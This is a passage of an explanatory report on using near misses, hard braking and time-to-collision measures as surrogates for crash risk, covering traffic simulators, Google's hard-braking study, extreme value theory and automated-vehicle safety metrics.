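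They also modelled five other junctions in four simulators and ran the results through SSAM. The number of conflicts in the morning peak hour depended heavily on the simulator:

| Junction | VISSIM | AIMSUN | PARAMICS | TEXAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 271 | 427 | 2,178 |
| 2 | 181 | 997 | 565 | 2,242 |
| 3 | 59 | 128 | 46 | 138 |
| 4 | 78 | 143 | 45 | 206 |
| 5 | 185 | 558 | 352 | 1,972 |

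For junction 1, the highest conflict count is about 26 times the lowest, so no single crash-to-conflict ratio could work for all four simulators. The rankings are more consistent, since junctions 1, 2 and 5 have the most conflicts in every simulator. But junction 5 has more than twice as many conflicts as junction 1 in VISSIM, and fewer than junction 1 in PARAMICS. An engineer can therefore use simulated conflicts to identify large differences between designs, but small differences may depend on the software.

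Simulated lane changes also need checking. The report describes a crash in which a vehicle abruptly changes lanes and stops, and a third vehicle hits it. An evaluator who counted such events without watching them could mistake a simulator fault for a dangerous merge.

### Google's hard-braking study

In January 2026, Google announced a much larger comparison of places. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compares hard braking on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia with roughly 1.7 million police-reported crashes from the previous ten years. The braking data came from the wheel speeds of cars using Google's Android Auto for navigation. The researchers counted a hard-braking event whenever deceleration passed a fixed threshold, which they do not state.

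Hard-braking events appeared on 18 times as many road segments as reported crashes did. But the braking data cover only September 2025, and the researchers plotted crashes month by month, so the difference would probably be smaller with several years of crash data.

The researchers modelled the number of crashes on each segment with negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than chance alone would explain. The model accounted for traffic volume, segment length, road type, ramps, lanes and bends. It used the logarithm of the hard-braking rate, so the coefficients translate into these differences, assuming a natural logarithm:

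| | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for hard braking | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Difference in crash rate where hard braking is twice as frequent | 17% higher | 1.4% higher |
| Coefficient for a ramp on the segment | 0.52 | 1.24 |
| Crash rate with a ramp compared with none | 1.7 times | 3.5 times |

Both hard-braking coefficients are statistically significant, but with so many segments, even a tiny relation can be significant. The Virginia coefficient is large enough to help engineers find dangerous roads, but the California coefficient is too small to add much to what they could learn from the road layout. The researchers can only suggest possible reasons for the difference, such as local traffic and driving habits.

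The higher crash rates on segments with ramps are consistent with merging being risky, but these segments also include traffic that is leaving the road or changing lanes. Li and colleagues describe one such segment, where US-101 meets I-880 in the San Francisco Bay Area. An on-ramp and an off-ramp are only about 100 m apart, so drivers joining and leaving must cross each other's paths at speed. The segment had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its hard-braking rate was over 70 times the average for California freeways.

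The relation between hard braking and crashes is weaker in the model than this example suggests. With the California coefficient, 70 times as much hard braking corresponds to a crash rate only about 9% higher. The researchers also picked this segment for its crash record, so it cannot show whether hard braking can be used to find dangerous merges.

The study's averages also suggest that the ratio of hard braking to crashes varies by road type. In California, there were about 4,000 hard-braking events per crash on local roads and about 600 on freeways. An engineer who applied the local-road ratio to a freeway would underestimate its crash rate by a factor of nearly seven.

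Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, suggest using hard braking as a leading measure of road safety. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) similarly recommends that engineers use such data alongside crash records for highways. Both papers propose using the data to find places that need attention. Arora and Li's Google data combine many drivers, with no test of whether the people who brake hard are the ones who crash. The braking data are also more recent than the crashes, so the relation between them can reflect only conditions that change slowly, such as road layout.

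### Near-crashes and individual drivers

To find out whether drivers with more near misses crash more, researchers have to follow the same people for a long time. In naturalistic studies, they put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and record everyday driving. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which reported its results in 2006, defined a near-crash as an event that required a rapid manoeuvre, close to the vehicle's limits, to avoid a crash.

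Davis and colleagues note that the 100-Car data fit the familiar pyramid of conflicts and crashes, but the same pyramid could appear if careful drivers had most of the near-crashes and careless drivers had most of the crashes. To rule that out, researchers have to compare the numbers of near-crashes and crashes driver by driver, allowing for how far and where each person drives.

Guo and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues cite, proposed two conditions for using near-crashes to study distracted driving. Near-crashes must have similar causes to crashes, and the frequencies of the two must be strongly correlated. Researchers usually test the second condition, because they can do so by applying statistical models to existing data. Testing the first requires detailed crash investigations and expert judgement.

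The first condition is hard to meet because the definition of a near-crash requires someone to react. A driver who looks away and hits the car ahead without braking never produces one. If such drivers cause many of the crashes, a count of emergency manoeuvres would miss the behaviour that matters most. The count would also make a driver who brakes hard because other people keep cutting in look worse, although the braking may prevent crashes.

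Even if hard braking identifies risky drivers, it might not identify risky roads. Virginia Tech's *Driver safety at forefront of VTTI research on hard-braking* (2021) describes how research by Feng Guo and students, including models that predict a driver's risk from the car's movements, drew Google's attention. Google was introducing a feature to steer drivers away from roads where people tend to brake hard. That feature needed separate evidence about roads, and the 2026 study, which Guo co-wrote, provides some.

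### Whether a near miss could have been a crash

One objection to using near misses is that the drivers may have been in control throughout. If a following driver had always intended to brake when TTC reached 2 seconds, TTC was never going to fall to zero. Olleja and colleagues found that 14 of 38 recorded near-crashes would have ended without contact even if nobody had braked.

Davis and colleagues propose a test for individual events. They reconstruct an encounter from video and calculate the weakest braking that would have avoided a collision. They then ask how likely it is that another driver in the same position would have braked less than that, using the decelerations that drivers chose in surprise braking tests. They applied the method to successive vehicles stopping on Interstate 94 in Minnesota:

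| Vehicles | Braking needed | Actual braking | Chance that it could have been a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.9 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 3.5 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 3.9 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 4.4 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 0.4% |
| 5 and 6 | 5.2 m/s² | 5.3 m/s² | 13.8% |

The chances add up to 0.142, so these five encounters would produce about one crash if repeated seven times with different drivers. Almost all of that total comes from the last pair. All the drivers braked only slightly harder than necessary, so a count of narrow escapes would treat the five events alike. Spare braking capacity matters more than the small margin, because a driver who needs only 1.9 m/s² can easily brake harder, while many drivers would not reach 5.2 m/s².

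The answer also depends on which part of the driver's response the evaluator varies. In the example merge, the follower needs to brake at only 0.63 m/s², so varying only the strength of emergency braking would give almost no chance of a crash. Varying the reaction time could produce crashes, because a follower able to brake at 8 m/s² has to start within about 3.7 seconds of the merging vehicle's entry, and one who looks at a phone for longer than that would hit the merging vehicle. To estimate the chance of a crash, the evaluator would need to know how often followers look away for that long.

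### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. Engineers use it to estimate how high a river might flood, for example. Applied to merging, it uses the most dangerous encounters to estimate how often one would reach a TTC of zero:

1. The evaluator divides the recording into blocks, such as hours of traffic at one ramp.
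2. From each block, the evaluator takes the lowest TTC and puts a minus sign in front of it, so that more dangerous values are larger. A TTC of 2.5 seconds becomes −2.5, and a collision is 0.
3. The evaluator fits a generalised extreme value distribution to these numbers. It has a location μ, which sets where the values lie, a scale σ, which sets their spread, and a shape ξ, which determines how quickly extreme values become rarer.
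4. The evaluator calculates the probability that the value for a block reaches zero:

P(crash in a block) = 1 − exp(−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Suppose the fit gives a location of −2.5 seconds, a scale of 0.6 and a shape of −0.1. The part in square brackets is then 0.583, and raising it to the power of 10 gives 0.0046. The probability of a crash is about 0.46% per block, or about one crash in 220 blocks.

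The result is extremely sensitive to the shape:

| Shape | Blocks with a TTC below 1.5 s | Crash probability per block | Blocks per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 14.9% | 0.46% | 220 |
| −0.2 | 12.3% | 0.013% | 7,800 |
| −0.25 | 10.9% | 0 | Never |

In 100 blocks, the first two shapes would give about 15 and 12 blocks with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. Chance could easily account for that difference, but the predicted crash rates differ by a factor of 35. With a shape of −0.25, the distribution ends at a TTC of 0.1 seconds, which rules out crashes. An evaluator should therefore report the range of crash rates consistent with the data, because a single estimate can look far more certain than it is.

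In a 1996 study described by Davis and colleagues, Campbell and colleagues applied the theory to recordings of drivers following other vehicles. Their fits to distance, TTC and available reaction time all gave crashes a probability of zero. They warned that the method works only if crashes and ordinary driving come from the same probability distribution.

That condition may fail in merges. Suppose one follower in 1,000 is distracted and has a 5% chance of hitting the merging vehicle, while the rest are attentive and almost never crash. There would then be about one crash in 20,000 merges, and distracted followers would cause nearly all of the crashes. A recording of 1,000 merges would contain about one distracted follower, so the fitted curve would mostly describe how attentive drivers behave.

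Researchers can reduce this problem by letting the distribution vary with conditions. In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko let it vary with traffic flow when they applied the theory to PET at junctions. Their predictions were consistent with the number of recorded crashes at some of the junctions.

Instead of using blocks, an evaluator can use every value beyond a chosen threshold. This keeps more data, but the result depends on the threshold, and the evaluator has to avoid counting one encounter several times. For these reasons, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) chose blocks in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*. They took the lowest two-dimensional TTC in each short time window, using data that automated vehicles recorded at 28 sites on a Miami road.

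Their model had an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.89 for encounters between vehicles, and 0.75 to 0.79 for encounters with kerbs and other road edges. However, they define crash risk as the probability that TTC falls below a critical threshold, so a model could score well without predicting recorded crashes. Their method detects contact between vehicles by comparing corners, so it could miss a sideswipe in which the corner of one vehicle strikes the middle of another's side.

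### Testing measures against unavoidable collisions

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, tested whether safety measures warn of a collision while there is still time to act. They replayed each trip using the other vehicles' recorded paths and checked at each moment whether the vehicle under test could still have escaped by braking, accelerating or steering. If it could not, they classified the moment as collision-unavoidable, and a useful measure should give an alarm before that point.

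They simulated 5,050 trips of 400 m on a three-lane motorway, of which 50 ended in a crash, and compared three measures:

| Measure | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| TTC | Both vehicles keep their speed |
| PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM) | Other vehicles keep their speed and direction, and the vehicle under test takes the best evasive action |
| Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM) | One other vehicle does the worst it can, and the vehicle under test responds as well as it can |

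MPrISM detected the largest share of dangerous moments, but more of its alarms were false. For example, it gave an alarm when another vehicle moved into the adjacent lane and stayed there, because it assumed the vehicle would keep moving sideways. PCM detected more dangerous moments than TTC did, with a similar share of false alarms.

TTC missed a crash in which another vehicle cut in, because that vehicle was not yet in the same lane. It also missed one in which two vehicles moved into the same lane from opposite sides, partly because the one ahead was faster. The researchers then analysed a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where an entering driver failed to give way. MPrISM gave an alarm 0.7 seconds before the collision became unavoidable and PCM gave one 0.5 seconds before, but TTC gave none.

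These failures apply to the one-lane version of TTC, which the researchers calculated only for the vehicle ahead. In the example merge, this version would never give an alarm for the merging vehicle, because the leader is faster and this version doesn't cover the follower. Two-dimensional TTC, calculated for every nearby vehicle, might have detected some of the crashes that the one-lane version missed.

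A much larger share of alarms would be false on real roads. Suppose a measure gives an alarm in 90% of trips that end in a crash and 1% of trips that do not. In the simulated set, it would give 45 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only one trip in a million ended in a crash, there would be about 11,000 false alarms for every correct one, so an operator could not treat each alarm as a narrowly avoided crash.

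The test also counts every alarm on a trip without a crash as false. Yan and colleagues chose this rule because they saw no objective way to identify near misses. The rule suits a warning system, but it prevents the test from showing whether vehicles with more alarms would eventually have more crashes. *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, an earlier paper on the method by Yan, Feng and colleagues, adds that the researchers assumed perfect detection of other vehicles, so real sensors could make all three measures less accurate.

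### From human drivers to automated vehicles

Almost all the evidence linking near misses to crashes comes from human drivers, but there are good reasons to apply it to automated vehicles. Comparing collision rates can take many millions of miles of driving, and developers need some indication of safety sooner. The physics is also the same, so a vehicle 3 m behind another at motorway speed has little room to stop whether a person or software is driving.

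When an automated vehicle merges, the vehicle behind it usually has a human driver. If the automated vehicle enters 20 m ahead of someone closing at 5 m/s, that driver needs the same braking and has the same reaction time as if a human had merged. Relations between near misses and collisions learned from human followers therefore have a reasonable chance of holding for this conflict, unless people behave differently around automated vehicles.

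They are less likely to hold when the automated vehicle has to avoid the collision itself, for instance when the vehicle ahead brakes. Davis and colleagues show that the crash-to-conflict ratio depends on how drivers choose their evasive action, and software may respond very differently from a person. Suppose a new version of the software has half as many near misses as human drivers, but each is three times as likely to end in a crash. Its crash rate would be 50% higher than theirs, but it would look safer if judged by near misses alone.

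Software can also crash for different reasons than people do. People crash when they are tired or distracted, while software may fail to detect a vehicle or wrongly predict its path. If it fails to detect the vehicle ahead, it might drive normally until impact, so its developers would see no earlier near misses. By contrast, software that often brakes for shadows produces many hard-braking events, and these may be more dangerous for the vehicle behind than a person's hard braking in response to a real hazard.

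The Michigan roundabout test gives a reason to doubt that near misses predict collisions. Autoware usually kept wide margins when entering the roundabout but still collided in a few hard cases. An automated vehicle can therefore collide without first having a series of close encounters.

An operator could test whether near misses predict crashes by comparing the two across several fleets or versions of its software. This would require enough crashes to estimate a crash rate for each fleet or version, but operators turn to near misses because they lack that many crashes. If the ratio of crashes to near misses turned out to be stable, the operator could use it to judge later versions sooner. A major change to how the software detects vehicles or brakes could alter the ratio, and the operator would then have to check it again.
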